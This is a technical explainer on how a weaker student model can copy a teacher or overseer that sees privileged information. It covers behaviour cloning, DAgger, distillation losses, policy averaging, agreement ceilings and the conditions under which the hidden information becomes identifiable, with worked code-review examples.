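# Can a weaker AI model learn to make the decisions of a better-informed overseer?

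## What it means to copy a better-informed overseer

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the student, learns a task by copying a teacher that can already do it. The teacher, which many papers call the expert, can be a person, a hand-written program or another trained model. The student learns a policy, which is a rule that gives the probability of each action for each thing the student might observe. The survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the goal as a policy that reproduces the expert's behaviour.

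Teacher and student often don't observe the same things. Osa and colleagues describe a person who demonstrates a path around an obstacle that the robot's sensors miss. The robot's data then contain a detour with no visible cause, and the robot learns to make it even when nothing is in the way.

Privileged information is whatever the teacher sees when it decides but the student does not see in use. In *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020) use the term "imitation gap" for the resulting difference between the teacher's policy and the best copy a student can make from its own observations.

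An overseer is a teacher that judges or directs the student's work. Some AI alignment proposals, such as iterated amplification, train a model to copy a person who has help that the model will lack. The problem of copying a better-informed teacher is older than those proposals, and most of the evidence on it comes from robots, driving simulators and small artificial worlds.

### An overseer that reviews code

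Suppose a company has an overseer that reviews changes to its software. The overseer sees the results of hidden tests, and it approves a change if the tests pass and blocks it if they fail. The company wants a cheaper model, the student, to make the same decisions. The student sees the code and a clue, such as a flag from a quick automatic check. The clue matches the test results 80% of the time.

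To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that half of all changes pass and that the clue is equally reliable for passes and failures. We also assume that the test results depend on settings on customers' machines that appear nowhere in the code, so reading the code adds no information beyond the clue.

A student that follows the clue makes the same decision as the overseer in 80 cases out of 100, so its agreement rate is 80%. No student, however large, can do better here, because the overseer decides one in five changes with the same clue differently, and nothing the student sees distinguishes those changes from the rest.

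### Behaviour cloning and DAgger

The simplest way to train a copy is behaviour cloning. Engineers record what the teacher did at each moment and what the student would have observed. They then train the student to predict the action from the observation, as they would train a program to label photographs. This is off-policy training, because every example comes from a situation that the teacher got into.

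That causes trouble in tasks with many steps. Once the student makes a mistake, it may land in a situation that no demonstration covers, where further mistakes are more likely. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give a bound on the damage in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the student errs with probability ε in the situations the teacher encounters, then over T steps the student's total penalty can exceed the teacher's by up to T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and 100 steps, the extra penalty can be as high as 10. The bound is tight in the sense that the extra penalty does grow with the square of T in some problems.

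Their remedy is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes it as behaviour cloning with an interactive loop for collecting data:

1. Record the teacher doing the task and train a first student by behaviour cloning.
2. Let the student act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Have the teacher label each of those situations with the action it would have taken there.
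4. Add the new labels to all the earlier data and train the next student on the whole set.
5. Repeat, and keep the student that does best on a validation test.

This is on-policy training because the examples come from situations the student got into. Ross and colleagues show that if a student has error rate ε in those situations, its total loss is at most uTε higher than the teacher's, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. With u equal to 1, the 10 units above shrink to 0.1. If the teacher cannot recover from a mistake, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

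But DAgger doesn't solve the problem of missing information. Its guarantee is relative to the lowest error that any policy available to the student can reach on the collected data. When the teacher acts on information the student can't see, that lowest error is above zero. In the code-review example it is 20%, and more rounds of labelling don't lower it.

Both procedures can use the teacher's bare decisions or its probabilities. Distillation means training a student to match a teacher's outputs or output probabilities. The usual measure of the mismatch between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q is the KL divergence, which is the sum, over all actions a, of p(a) × log(p(a)/q(a)). It is zero only when p and q are equal, and swapping them changes its value. Osa and colleagues explain that if the teacher's distribution has several peaks and the student can't reproduce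 them all, minimising the divergence with p first gives a student that averages over the peaks, while putting q first gives one that concentrates on a single peak.

### Why anyone trains from a teacher that sees more

Researchers choose a teacher that the student can't fully copy mainly because it is convenient. Weihs and colleagues give the example of navigation, where researchers commonly build the teacher from a shortest-path algorithm that reads the environment's map. Standard methods already find the shortest route on a known map, so the teacher is easy to build even though navigating from camera images is still a research problem.

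Such a teacher also gives the student a target at every step. The main alternative to imitation, reinforcement learning, trains a policy by trial and error to earn a higher numerical reward. If the reward arrives only when the whole task succeeds, a student that never succeeds by luck has nothing to learn from. Osa and colleagues see the expert's role as reducing the large amount of trial and error needed, and they cite a theoretical result that imitation can reduce the number of samples required by an exponential factor.

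Researchers have applied the same reasoning to language models. In *Overview of self-distillation and privileged information distillation*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) consider a model that almost never answers some hard problem correctly. Reinforcement learning can then only teach it what not to do. But the same model may succeed when its prompt includes a hint or a solution, and it can then teach the version without the hint. *One Symptom, Three Levers*, a review of these methods by Robert and Qader (2026), describes such a teacher as "no stronger than the student, only better informed".

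### Where the idea came from

Vapnik and Vashist (2009), in *A new learning paradigm*, gave the idea its current name, learning using privileged information. Vapnik had earlier called it learning using *hidden* information. In ordinary supervised learning, each training example pairs an input x with a label y. Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) define the new setting by adding a third item, x*, which an "intelligent teacher" supplies during training but not at test time. Gavrilov (2012), in *SVM+*, a set of slides on the 2009 paper, gives a medical example in which x is a patient's symptoms today, x* is how they develop over the next three months, and y is the outcome of the treatment after a year.

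This work aimed to make learning faster. Under favourable conditions, a classifier's excess error shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of training examples. Under unfavourable conditions, it shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. A thousand examples at the fast rate can reduce the error as much as a million at the slow rate. Vapnik hoped that a good teacher's explanations would bring learning on a hard problem closer to the fast rate. In this tradition, the student had to get the labels right but did not have to agree with the teacher on every case.

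*Unifying distillation and privileged information* (Lopez-Paz, Bottou and colleagues, 2015) combined this line of work with distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had developed to compress large models into small ones. The procedure trains a teacher on x* and y, computes the teacher's probabilities for each training example, and then trains a student that takes only x as input. A weight λ between 0 and 1 sets how much the student learns from the teacher's probabilities rather than the true labels, and at λ = 1 it learns only from the teacher's probabilities.

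They advised against the more obvious plan of training the student to predict x* from x and then act on the prediction. If x is an image of a biopsy and x* is an oncologist's written report, predicting the report is probably harder than telling whether the tissue is cancerous.

Self-driving research made the idea popular in control problems. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), Chen, Zhou and colleagues first trained a "cheating" agent in the driving simulator CARLA, giving it a bird's-eye map with the true positions of lanes, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights. This agent then taught a student that had one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a navigation command. Chen and colleagues describe the two stages as learning to act and then to see.

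The privileged teacher by itself did not help. A student that copied the simulator's autopilot directly finished 20% of the test routes, and one that copied the privileged teacher by plain behaviour cloning finished 16%. The gains came because the researchers could query the teacher freely. Using DAgger raised the figure to 64%. Having the teacher instead supply a target for every possible command in each situation (such as what to do if the instruction were "turn left") raised it to 96%, and combining the two methods raised it to 100%. The researchers also tried the plan that Lopez-Paz and colleagues had warned against, training one network to draw the map from the camera image and another to drive from it. That version finished between 30% and 65% of routes, depending on the conditions and training data.

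### Three ways to fall short of the teacher

A student may disagree with a better-informed teacher because of any of three shortfalls, each of which needs a different remedy. Variations on the code-review example show how they differ.

- **Information the student cannot get.** The test results depend on customers' settings, which the student never sees. A larger student or more training data would not help. Only a better clue would.
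- **Information the student could work out but doesn't.** Suppose the results depend on the code alone. A strong enough reader could trace the program and predict every failure. The student is too weak to do so and falls back on the clue, but the answer was in front of it all along.
- **Ability the student lacks even with the same view.** Suppose the student receives the full test report. One test in it fails at random, and the overseer can tell that this failure is meaningless. The student can't, and it blocks a sound change.

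In Hinton's original form of distillation, the large model and the small one receive the same input, so the small model lacks only ability. In Vapnik's setting, the teacher provides extra information, x*, which the student may or may not be able, in principle, to compute for itself.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues ran four small simulations that show how much this matters. Each student was a simple linear classifier trained on 200 examples of 50 numbers each.

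| What the teacher sees | Student alone | Student taught by the teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact distance to the boundary between the classes, where the labels are noisy | 88% | 95% | 96% |
| The 3 inputs that matter, the same 3 every time | 89% | 97% | 98% |
| Clean inputs, where the student's are noisy | 68% | 70% | 90% |
| The 3 inputs that matter, a different 3 each time | 55% | 56% | 96% |

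In the first two rows, the student's input determines everything the teacher sees. The student alone had too little data to find the pattern, and the teacher closed nearly the whole gap. In the third row, noise has destroyed part of the information, and the two-point improvement was not statistically significant.

Lopez-Paz and colleagues say the student fails in the last row because a linear classifier cannot represent the rule. But the student also lacks information. Their simulation picks the three relevant inputs at random for each example, and nothing in the 50 numbers shows which three they are, so a more powerful student would still have fallen far short of the teacher.

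### The same decisions, or equally good results

"Matching the overseer" can mean making the same decisions or doing the job equally well. Ross and colleagues use one function to measure disagreement with the teacher and another to measure how poorly the learner does the task. The two usually differ, though they can coincide, for instance when the task is to predict the teacher's choices.

In the code-review example, suppose that approving a faulty change does ten times as much harm as blocking a sound one. Over 100 changes, a student that follows the clue approves 10 faulty changes and blocks 10 sound ones, which does as much harm as blocking 110 sound changes. A student that blocks everything blocks only 50 sound changes. It does less than half the harm, even though it agrees with the overseer 50% of the time instead of 80%. Training on the overseer's decisions alone would not reveal this,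 because the overseer sees the test results and makes neither mistake, so its decisions don't show how harmful each mistake is.

A student can also match its teacher's results while making different decisions. Chen and colleagues compared their camera student with its cheating teacher on NoCrash, a benchmark that counts a route as a success if the car arrives in time without a serious collision. In a town where neither had trained, but in familiar weather, the student succeeded on 100%, 94% and 51% of routes in empty, regular and dense traffic, and the teacher on 100%, 95% and 46%. These success rates are similar, but they don't show how often the two steered alike.

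In unfamiliar weather, the student dropped to 70%, 62% and 39%, while the teacher, whose map looks the same in rain and sunshine, stayed at 100%, 93% and 45%. The camera image presumably still contained most of what the student needed. If so, the student dropped mainly because it failed to work out information that it could have gotten from the image.

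## Proofs about information the student never gets

In the code-review example, no student could agree with the overseer more than 80% of the time. Short proofs extend that result to any task where the teacher acts on information the student never receives. They give the exact policy an ideal student learns and how much training loss it can never remove.

### Why the best copy is an average

Here z is what the student observes, r is the privileged information and a is an action. The teacher's policy is p(a | z, r), the probability of action a when the teacher sees both z and r. The student's policy, q(a | z), does not depend on r, so the student must behave the same way in all cases that look alike to it.

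Engineers usually train the student to minimise cross-entropy, which adds −log q(a | z) to the loss each time the teacher takes action a in situation z. For any one observation z, three steps give the best student:

1. Average the loss over the teacher's actions and over r. This gives the average over r of −Σ p(a | z, r) log q(a | z), where the sum runs over all actions.
2. The term log q(a | z) is the same for every r, so the averaging affects only the teacher's probabilities. Call the result p̄(a | z): the teacher's policy averaged over the values of r that occur together with z. The loss is now −Σ p̄(a | z) log q(a | z).
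3. By a standard result called Gibbs' inequality, an expression of this form is smallest when the two distributions are equal. The best student therefore plays q(a | z) = p̄(a | z).

Weihs and colleagues call this policy averaging. Their proof assumes the student can represent any policy that depends only on its observations, so the averaging results from missing information rather than a lack of ability.

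*Self-Distilled RLVR* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) and *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (Hossain, Kousar and Tourni, 2026) prove the same result for language models. Both study on-policy self-distillation, in which a model (the student) writes a solution to a problem while a copy of it (the teacher), which also sees a reference solution, supplies target probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word). Here z is the problem and the text so far, r is the reference solution and a is the next token. Both papers find that the best student gives each next token the teacher's probability for it, averaged over the reference solutions that are possible given what the student sees.

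The weights in this average come from the training data. In the code-review example, half of all changes pass, so the overseer approves 80% of changes with a good clue and 20% of those with a bad one. If the company instead collects its training data from a careful team whose changes pass 90% of the time, the overseer approves 97% of changes with a good clue and 69% of those with a bad one. A student that copies these averages will usually approve a change even when the clue is bad, and will keep doing so if the company later moves it to a less careful team.

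### The loss that never goes away

Many engineers use the KL divergence with the teacher's probabilities first, or forward KL, in place of cross-entropy. The two differ only by the teacher's own randomness, which the student can't affect, so the best student is the same. But the KL divergence shows more clearly what remains once the student has learned all it can. Multiplying and dividing by p̄(a | z) inside the logarithm splits the loss in two:

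average KL(teacher ‖ student) = average KL(teacher ‖ averaged teacher) + KL(averaged teacher ‖ student)

The second term falls to zero if the student learns the average. The first term doesn't depend on the student, so training can't change it. It equals the conditional mutual information I(A;R|Z), which measures how much knowing the hidden information R helps predict the teacher's action A once the student's observation Z is known. It is zero only when, for each z, the teacher would act with the same probabilities for every r that could occur with it.

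In the code-review example, the ideal student approves with probability 0.8 after a good clue and 0.2 after a bad one. Its remaining loss is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 ≈ 0.72 bits per decision, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Without the clue, the loss would be one bit, so the clue reduces it by 0.28 bits.

The student is uncertain even though the overseer never is. More generally, Hossain and colleagues prove that the averaged policy has at least as much entropy (a measure of uncertainty) as the teacher's policies have on average. A student can therefore become more uncertain as it gets closer to the best possible copy of a confident teacher.

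The split also separates missing information from missing ability. Suppose a student approves 90% of changes with a good clue and 10% of those with a bad one. Its loss is 0.72 + 0.06 bits, and more training or a larger model can reduce only the 0.06. *PAST* (Feng, Feng and Chen, 2026) extends this to students that can't represent the averaged policy. They still do best by getting as close to that policy as they can, so their limited ability doesn't change the target.

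It is harder to say how much of the loss is permanent when the student is a language model. Yang, Qin and colleagues claim that a student can never eliminate the gap, whatever its capacity. They argue that a problem usually has several valid solutions, and that a student that can't deduce the reference solution should treat it as random. Hossain and colleagues are more careful, pointing out that each problem in their data comes with one fixed reference solution, so a capable enough student could in principle infer information about that solution from the problem.

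The definition supports the more careful reading. Mutual information depends on how r varies once z is fixed, not on how hard r is to compute. If a problem has only one possible solution, the solution adds no information to the problem, so I(A;R|Z) is zero however hard the problem is. A weak student's loss then comes entirely from the second term, which a stronger student could reduce. If a problem has several solutions and the teacher steers towards the one it holds, the first term is above zero for every student. The theorem doesn't show which case dominates in practice.

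### A ceiling on agreement

A student that learns the averaged policy perfectly can still fall short of the best agreement rate. After a good clue, the overseer approves 80% of changes. If the student samples its decisions, it also approves 80%, but it chooses which ones independently of the test results, so the two agree in 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of cases. If the student always takes the more likely action, in this case approving, they agree in 80%.

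The general ceiling follows from the same calculation. Given z, a student with policy q agrees with the teacher with probability Σ q(a | z) p̄(a | z). This is a weighted average of the numbers p̄(a | z), and a weighted average can't exceed the largest number in it. So no student's agreement rate can exceed

the average over z of max p̄(a | z),

where the maximum is over actions. In words, the ceiling is the expected probability of the teacher's likeliest action given what the student sees. A student reaches it by always taking that action.

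The leftover loss does not determine the ceiling. If a teacher ignores its privileged information and tosses a fair coin between two equally good actions, the leftover loss is zero and a student can copy the policy exactly, yet their separate coin tosses agree only half the time. A second teacher prefers the same action whatever r is, but chooses it with probability 0.99 for one value of r and 0.6 for another, and both values are equally common. The leftover loss is then about 0.21 bits, although student and teacher will always agree if both take their most likely action. Someone who wants to know whether a student makes the overseer's decisions should therefore measure the agreement rate directly, and say whether the two sample their actions or take the most likely one.

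The averaged probabilities are also useful because they accurately forecast what the overseer would decide. In the version of the example where approving a faulty change does ten times as much harm as blocking a sound one, approval makes sense only if the change passes with probability above 10/11, or 91%. An engineer who knows these harms can see the student's 80% and block the change, but would lack that number if the student reported only its more likely decision.

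### How the loss function changes the copy

The averaging result depends on the loss. Training with cross-entropy or forward KL averages the *probabilities* of actions. When the action is a number, such as a steering angle, engineers often use squared error, which averages the *actions*.

Suppose a robot drives towards an obstacle. The teacher knows which side the destination is on and steers 30 degrees left or right, each half the time, while the student's camera shows the same picture in both cases. If the student outputs the angle s, its average squared error is the variance of the teacher's angle plus the squared difference between s and the teacher's mean angle. The variance is fixed, so the student minimizes the error by outputting the mean, which is zero degrees. The robot then hits the obstacle, which the teacher never does.

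A student trained with cross-entropy on a discrete set of angles would go left half the time and right half the time, so it would often pick the wrong side but wouldn't crash. Squared error is equivalent to cross-entropy for a student whose policy must be a bell curve of fixed width. The collision therefore happens only if the student lacks the information and its form of policy can't express "left or right, but not straight on".

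Some methods use the reverse KL divergence, which puts the student's probabilities first. For a fixed z, the loss is Σ q(a | z) log q(a | z) minus Σ q(a | z) times the average over r of log p(a | z, r). Averaging logarithms corresponds to taking a geometric mean, which multiplies probabilities instead of adding them. The best student policy is therefore the geometric mean of the teacher's policies, scaled so that its probabilities add up to 1. The same result follows from the training signal that Yang, Qin and colleagues derive for reverse KL, which is log p minus log q for each token the student writes. Averaged over r, this signal is equal for all tokens exactly when the student's policy is the scaled geometric mean.

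A geometric mean gives a low value to any action that the teacher would almost rule out for some r. Suppose the teacher has three actions and two equally likely values of r:

| | Left | Right | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, first value of r | 90% | 1% | 9% |
| Teacher, second value of r | 1% | 90% | 9% |
| Best student under forward KL | 45.5% | 45.5% | 9% |
| Best student under reverse KL | 34% | 34% | 32% |

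Stopping is never the teacher's most likely action, but the teacher never gives it a probability near zero, so the reverse-KL student stops far more often.

With only two actions, reverse KL makes the student more decisive. Suppose the code-review overseer approves with probability 0.99 when the tests pass and 0.01 when they fail. After a good clue, the best student approves 79% of the time under forward KL and 94% under reverse KL. If these students sample their decisions, they agree with the overseer in 67% and 76% of cases, respectively. If the overseer is completely certain, as in the original example, reverse KL is infinite for every student, because the overseer gives each action probability zero for some value of r.

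Training code often departs from all of these formulas. The self-distillation method that Hossain and colleagues examine caps how much each possible next token can add to the forward KL. They show that once a token reaches the cap, the loss stops rewarding the student for making it more likely. The remaining terms then push down the token's raw score, even though the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student does. The usual cap of 0.05 removed 97% of the positive part of the divergence on solutions that reached the right answer and 94% on those that didn't. They therefore say their averaging proof describes the uncapped loss and isn't an exact account of the training method.

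### Poisoned Doors: the best copy can be a bad policy

A perfect average of a good teacher's policies can still do badly at the task. Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a game called Poisoned Doors. In the four-door version, door 1 has a lock whose code never changes, and opening the door earns 1 point. The other three doors are unlocked. In each round, one of them, chosen at random, has a reward of 2 points behind it, and the other two each have a penalty of 2 points. The teacher knows where the reward is and always opens that door.

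The student sees three identical doors, so the averaged policy opens each with probability 1/3. Its expected score is

1/3 × 2 + 2/3 × (−2) = −2/3.

A student that ignores the teacher, finds the code by trial and error, and enters it every time earns 1. With N doors in total, a student that copies the teacher earns −2(N−3)/(N−1) on average, which approaches −2 as N grows.

The copier agrees with the teacher in a third of rounds, the most any student can in this game. The student that enters the code never agrees with the teacher, but it scores 5/3 points more per round than the copier. So in this game, training a student for agreement leads to a lower score than training it for results.

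The averaged policy fails because it contains only actions that the teacher takes for some value of r. The teacher always knows where the reward is, so it never chooses door 1, the safe choice for someone who doesn't know. More demonstrations or more rounds of DAgger wouldn't help. Weihs and colleagues point out that switching to reinforcement learning after imitation is also worse than never having imitated. The student would first have to unlearn its habit of opening the other doors and then find the code by chance. Their method, ADVISOR, has the student learn from reward when it can't reproduce the teacher's choice.

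Something similar happens when an uninformed student ought to search. In another of their examples, a student starts in the middle of a corridor, sees only a short distance, and has to reach a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end has the goal and walks straight there. When the training data cover all situations evenly, the averaged policy steps left or right at random until an end comes into view. If each end is 10 steps away and the student sees one step ahead, this random walk takes an average of 81 steps to see an end and 91 to reach the goal. The student would average 19 steps if it picked a direction, walked until it saw the end, and turned back if the goal wasn't there. The teacher takes 10 steps and never turns back, so it never shows the student how to search.

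### A perfect teacher that transfers nothing

In Poisoned Doors the student at least changes its behaviour. Feng and colleagues construct a case in which the student doesn't change at all, although the teacher succeeds every time. In the method they study, the teacher's privileged information includes the student's finished attempt, so the teacher can look ahead at what the student went on to write.

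The task is to write a string of T binary digits, and a checker accepts only the two strings whose digits are all the same. The proof goes as follows:

1. The student picks each digit with a fair coin. Two of the 2^T possible strings are correct, so it succeeds with probability 2^(1−T). With 10 digits, that is 1 in 512.
2. The teacher looks at the last digit of the student's finished attempt and recommends that digit at every position. If the teacher writes a string this way, all its digits are the same, so it always succeeds.
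3. During training, the student sees only the digits it has written so far. These reveal nothing about the last digit, because the coin tosses are independent. From the student's side, the teacher recommends 0 half the time and 1 half the time.
4. The averaged teacher is therefore a fair coin at every position, which is exactly what the student already plays. Training leaves it unchanged.

The leftover loss is one bit per digit, which equals the whole divergence between teacher and student. Someone who judged the teacher by its success rate, or by how much it disagrees with the student, would wrongly expect the student to learn a lot.

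The student has all the information it needs for the task. It could succeed every time by writing only zeros, or by repeating its first digit. It doesn't learn to do so because the teacher bases its advice on the one digit the student can't see, and the student's own random attempts hide the pattern in that advice. Training on strings that the teacher wrote would work. Every digit in them equals the one before, so the student would learn to repeat its first digit and always succeed. On-policy training often protects a student from its own mistakes, but in this construction it stops the student from learning.

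Feng and colleagues also prove a condition under which some of the teacher's help reaches the student. They score each possible next step by the student's chance of success if it takes that step and then continues as it normally would. If the teacher's recommendations raise this score on average over the hidden information, the averaged policy keeps all of that gain.

For example, suppose the student succeeds 60% of the time when it finishes the work after step A and 40% of the time after step B, and it currently picks between them at random. The teacher recommends A with probability 0.9 for one value of r and 0.5 for another, and both values are equally common. The averaged policy picks A 70% of the time, which raises the chance of success from 50% to 54%. In the binary-string task, the gain is zero because pushes towards 0 and towards 1 cancel out. The student's own chance of finishing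 the job is therefore a better guide to a teacher's usefulness than the teacher's success rate.

### When a better-informed teacher speeds up learning

Averaging does no harm when the student's job is to predict something. In a standard example from online shopping, whether a shopper clicked on a product helps predict whether they bought it, but the shop must rank its products before anyone clicks. *Toward Understanding Privileged Features Distillation in Learning-to-Rank* (Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2022) studies a method in which a teacher learns to predict purchases from all the data, including clicks, and a student without the clicks then learns from the teacher's predictions.

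If the teacher's predictions are accurate, their average given what the student sees is the best prediction anyone could make from the student's data, so the student is right to learn it. In Poisoned Doors, however, the average of the best decisions isn't the best decision. The shop's student still can't match the teacher on individual products, but it can learn to rank them with fewer labelled examples.

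Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues prove this for a linear model. The outcome is the sum of a part that depends on d visible features, a part that depends on hidden features, and random noise. Let σ² be the variance of the noise and h² the variance from the hidden features. There are n examples with known outcomes and m without. Up to constant factors, the expected squared error in the student's estimated weights is:

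- d(σ² + h²)/n if the student learns from the known outcomes alone.
- dσ²/n + dh²/(n + m), plus a remainder of order 1/(nm), if it learns from the teacher.

The effect of the hidden features looks like extra noise to a student learning on its own. The teacher can estimate that effect from the n labelled examples and then make predictions for all n + m. The effect still looks random to the student, but it now averages out over n + m examples instead of n. If σ² and h² are equal and there are 99 unlabelled examples for every labelled one, the error falls by almost half. The formula gives no improvement if there are no unlabelled examples.

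The experiments fit this account. On three public collections of search results, students with a privileged teacher scored 9.5%, 3.7% and 4.5% higher than students without one on a standard measure of how well a system ranks its top eight results. Students whose teacher saw only the visible features gained at most 1%, so most of the benefit came from the hidden features. The advantage of having a privileged teacher over one that saw only the visible features also grew as positive labels became rarer.

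The teacher needed the visible features too. When it was given only the hidden ones, as in the procedure of Lopez-Paz and colleagues, the student scored 7.7% above the untaught student on one collection but 5.4% and 15% below it on the others. This is partly because such a teacher predicts poorly. Also, if the hidden features are unrelated to the visible ones, the teacher's predictions are pure noise to the student.

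On data from Amazon's search logs, the most predictive feature hidden from the student produced the best teacher but not the best student. In the table, a model trained without any teacher has a ranking score of 1.

| Hidden feature | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.028 |
| Position of the product on the page | 1.182 | 1.078 |
| Whether the shopper clicked | 2.121 | 1.082 |
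| Whether the shopper added it to the cart | 2.292 | 1.073 |

The last three students' scores are so close that their order may be due to chance, and Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues report no error margins for these figures. But doubling the teacher's score clearly barely helped the student. The researchers also ran a more controlled test on public data, in which they generated a hidden feature and varied how closely it tracked the label. The pattern was the same, with the student's score rising at first as the feature became more predictive and then falling.

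Two different effects can cause the fall. One is that the teacher has to learn what its extra features mean from a limited number of labelled examples. Yang, Sanghavi and colleagues give a formula for this and a small example with 10 visible features, 10 hidden ones of decreasing importance, 30 labelled examples and 200 unlabelled ones. The two main terms of the formula give these errors:

| Hidden features the teacher sees | Student's error |
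|---|---|
| 0 | 321 |
| 3 | 239 |
| 6 | 212 |
| 8 | 226 |
| 10 | 268 |

The first few hidden features explain much of the variation. The last few explain little, but the teacher still has to estimate a weight for each of them, and with 20 weights and 30 examples it fits much of the noise, which the student then learns. The numbers show only the shape of the curve, since a student with all its weights set to zero would have an error of about 10. The fall also depends on the small sample. With a hundred times as many examples of both kinds, the same formula favours the teacher that sees all ten hidden features.

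The other effect comes from a hidden feature that reveals the label's random noise, not from having too many features. In the controlled test, the researchers built the hidden feature from the same random draws as the label, so at full strength the two were identical. A teacher that sees such a feature predicts the noise along with the underlying pattern. Its predictions are then as noisy as the original labels, and the student gains nothing from learning from them instead. The teacher helps most when its extra information explains a good part of the variation in the label but not the random part, because its predictions then filter out the noise.

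## Conditions under which the student's decisions match the teacher's

A student can copy its teacher exactly if, given what the student observes, the teacher's action depends on nothing else that the teacher sees. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, write this condition as

a ⊥ o_T | o_S,

which means that for anyone who knows the student's observation o_S, the teacher's observation o_T gives no further help in predicting the teacher's action a. It holds in exactly the cases where I(A;R|Z), the part of the loss that training can't remove, is zero. Otherwise, some situations look the same to the student while the teacher acts differently in them. In one of Mammadov and colleagues' grid worlds, for example, the teacher sees every neighbouring square and can head straight for the goal. The student sees only the three squares in front of it, so it sometimes has to turn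 and look before it can tell which way to go.

The student needs enough information to determine the teacher's action, but it doesn't need everything the teacher knows. If the code-review overseer sees the author's name but never uses it, the student loses nothing by not knowing the name. A student with enough information can still fail, because a small model may be unable to represent the policy that would match the teacher's. The teacher's policy is called realizable if some policy available to the student reproduces it exactly.

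In long tasks, even a small mismatch can matter. Mammadov and colleagues cite a worst-case bound for behaviour cloning in a setting where a reward counts γ times as much for each step it is delayed. If the average mismatch between the two policies is at most ε, the student's total reward falls short of the teacher's by at most 2√2 × √ε/(1 − γ)² times the largest possible reward for one step. With γ = 0.9 and a mismatch of 0.0001, the bound allows a shortfall of 2.8 times that one-step reward, and the highest possible total is 10 times it.

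### When the history reveals the hidden fact

Suppose the code-review student gets several clues instead of one. Each matches the hidden test result 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. A student that follows the majority makes the overseer's decision 80% of the time with one clue, 89.6% with three and 94.2% with five. Adding only a second clue doesn't improve on 80%, because the student's decision stays the same when the two clues agree, and it has no reason to favor either one when they disagree.

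With three clues, the improvement comes from the 52% of cases where all three agree. The odds that they are right are then 64 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for a single clue. When the clues split two to one, the odds that the majority is right are still only 4 to 1. The clues must also be independent, since five copies of the same clue would leave the student at 80% accuracy.

In many tasks, the student gets clues about what the teacher knows only while acting. In *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022) study tasks in which the teacher knows a fact that is hidden from the student and stays the same throughout an episode. The student has only its history, which is what it has observed and done so far. They ask whether the student's average reward per step approaches the teacher's as the episode gets longer, so that early mistakes eventually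 stop mattering.

In a code-review version, suppose that either all the changes in a batch pass or all fail, and the student gets a new clue before each decision. A student that follows the majority of its clues so far agrees with the overseer on 87% of decisions over a batch of five, and its agreement rate approaches 100% as batches get longer.

Swamy and colleagues' result depends on two properties of the task:

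- **Identifiability.** As the history grows, it must reveal whatever about the hidden fact affects the value of an action. Formally, take any relevant function f(s, a, c) of the visible situation s, the action a and the hidden fact c, such as the teacher's expected future reward. There must be a function of the history and the action alone whose expected difference from f shrinks to zero.
- **Recoverability.** A mistake must not cost too much if the teacher takes over afterwards. The maximum cost of one wrong action plays the same part as u in Ross and colleagues' bound for DAgger.

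Identifiability would fail if the clues were right only half the time, however many the student collected, or if the hidden fact changed at random at every step and left no trace. The assumption also has to hold whatever policy the student follows. This excludes tasks such as the corridor in the previous section, where a student that never goes to look might never find out where the goal is. Recoverability holds in the batch example because a wrong decision doesn't affect the decisions after it. It would fail if approving one faulty change took the customer's system down for the rest of the batch, because the student would learn the truth too late for it to help.

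Swamy and colleagues prove that when a student is trained on-policy with the teacher's labels, the long-run gap between its reward per step and the teacher's is at most u × ε, where ε is the error that remains late in the episode. The gap disappears if u is finite and the history eventually reveals enough for ε to reach zero. They prove a similar guarantee for methods that let the student act and compare its rewards with the teacher's, without asking the teacher for labels.

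Their bound for off-policy training is much weaker because it adds up the errors from every step, including the first. They also show that in some tasks the gap in reward stays about as large as this bound allows, even though the student's error on the teacher's data falls to zero as the episode goes on.

In the batch example, every decision in the overseer's records is the same as the previous one in its batch, so a student trained by behaviour cloning learns to repeat the previous decision and ignore later clues. But when the student is used, the previous decision is its own. In one batch out of five, the first clue misleads the student, and it repeats the wrong decision for the whole batch. It therefore agrees with the overseer 80% of the time, however many clues it receives. Swamy and colleagues observed this behaviour in a simple choice task and call it latching.

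One explanation for the off-policy student's errors uses Bayes' rule. The student in effect estimates the hidden fact as if the teacher had chosen all the past actions. Suppose the teacher makes a mistake 1% of the time. Each of the teacher's past decisions then shifts the odds by a factor of 99, while a clue shifts them by a factor of only 4. A student that mistakes its own decisions for the teacher's becomes more confident each time it repeats one, and the clues can't outweigh the repeated decisions.

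DAgger avoids this because the overseer also labels batches that the student started badly. In those batches, the clues predict the overseer's label well and the previous decision predicts it poorly, so the student learns to count clues. On-policy training teaches the student to interpret its own history correctly, but doesn't give it any more information when it is deployed.

### When the student can almost decode the hidden state

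Hidden information is decodable if the student can work it out from what it has observed so far. Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *To Distill or Decide?*, measure how far a task falls short of this. At each step t, the history gives every possible hidden state s a probability b_t(s), which they call the belief. The decodability error is the average chance that the most likely state is not the true one:

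ε_t = average of (1 − max b_t(s)).

With one, three and five clues, this error in the code-review example is 20%, 10.4% and 5.8%. Song and colleagues prove that, if total reward for the task lies between 0 and 1, then over T steps

teacher's value − student's value ≤ 2 × (ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_T).

When the student is the ideal copy, which averages the teacher's policies weighted by the belief, the value lost is at most twice the summed decodability error.

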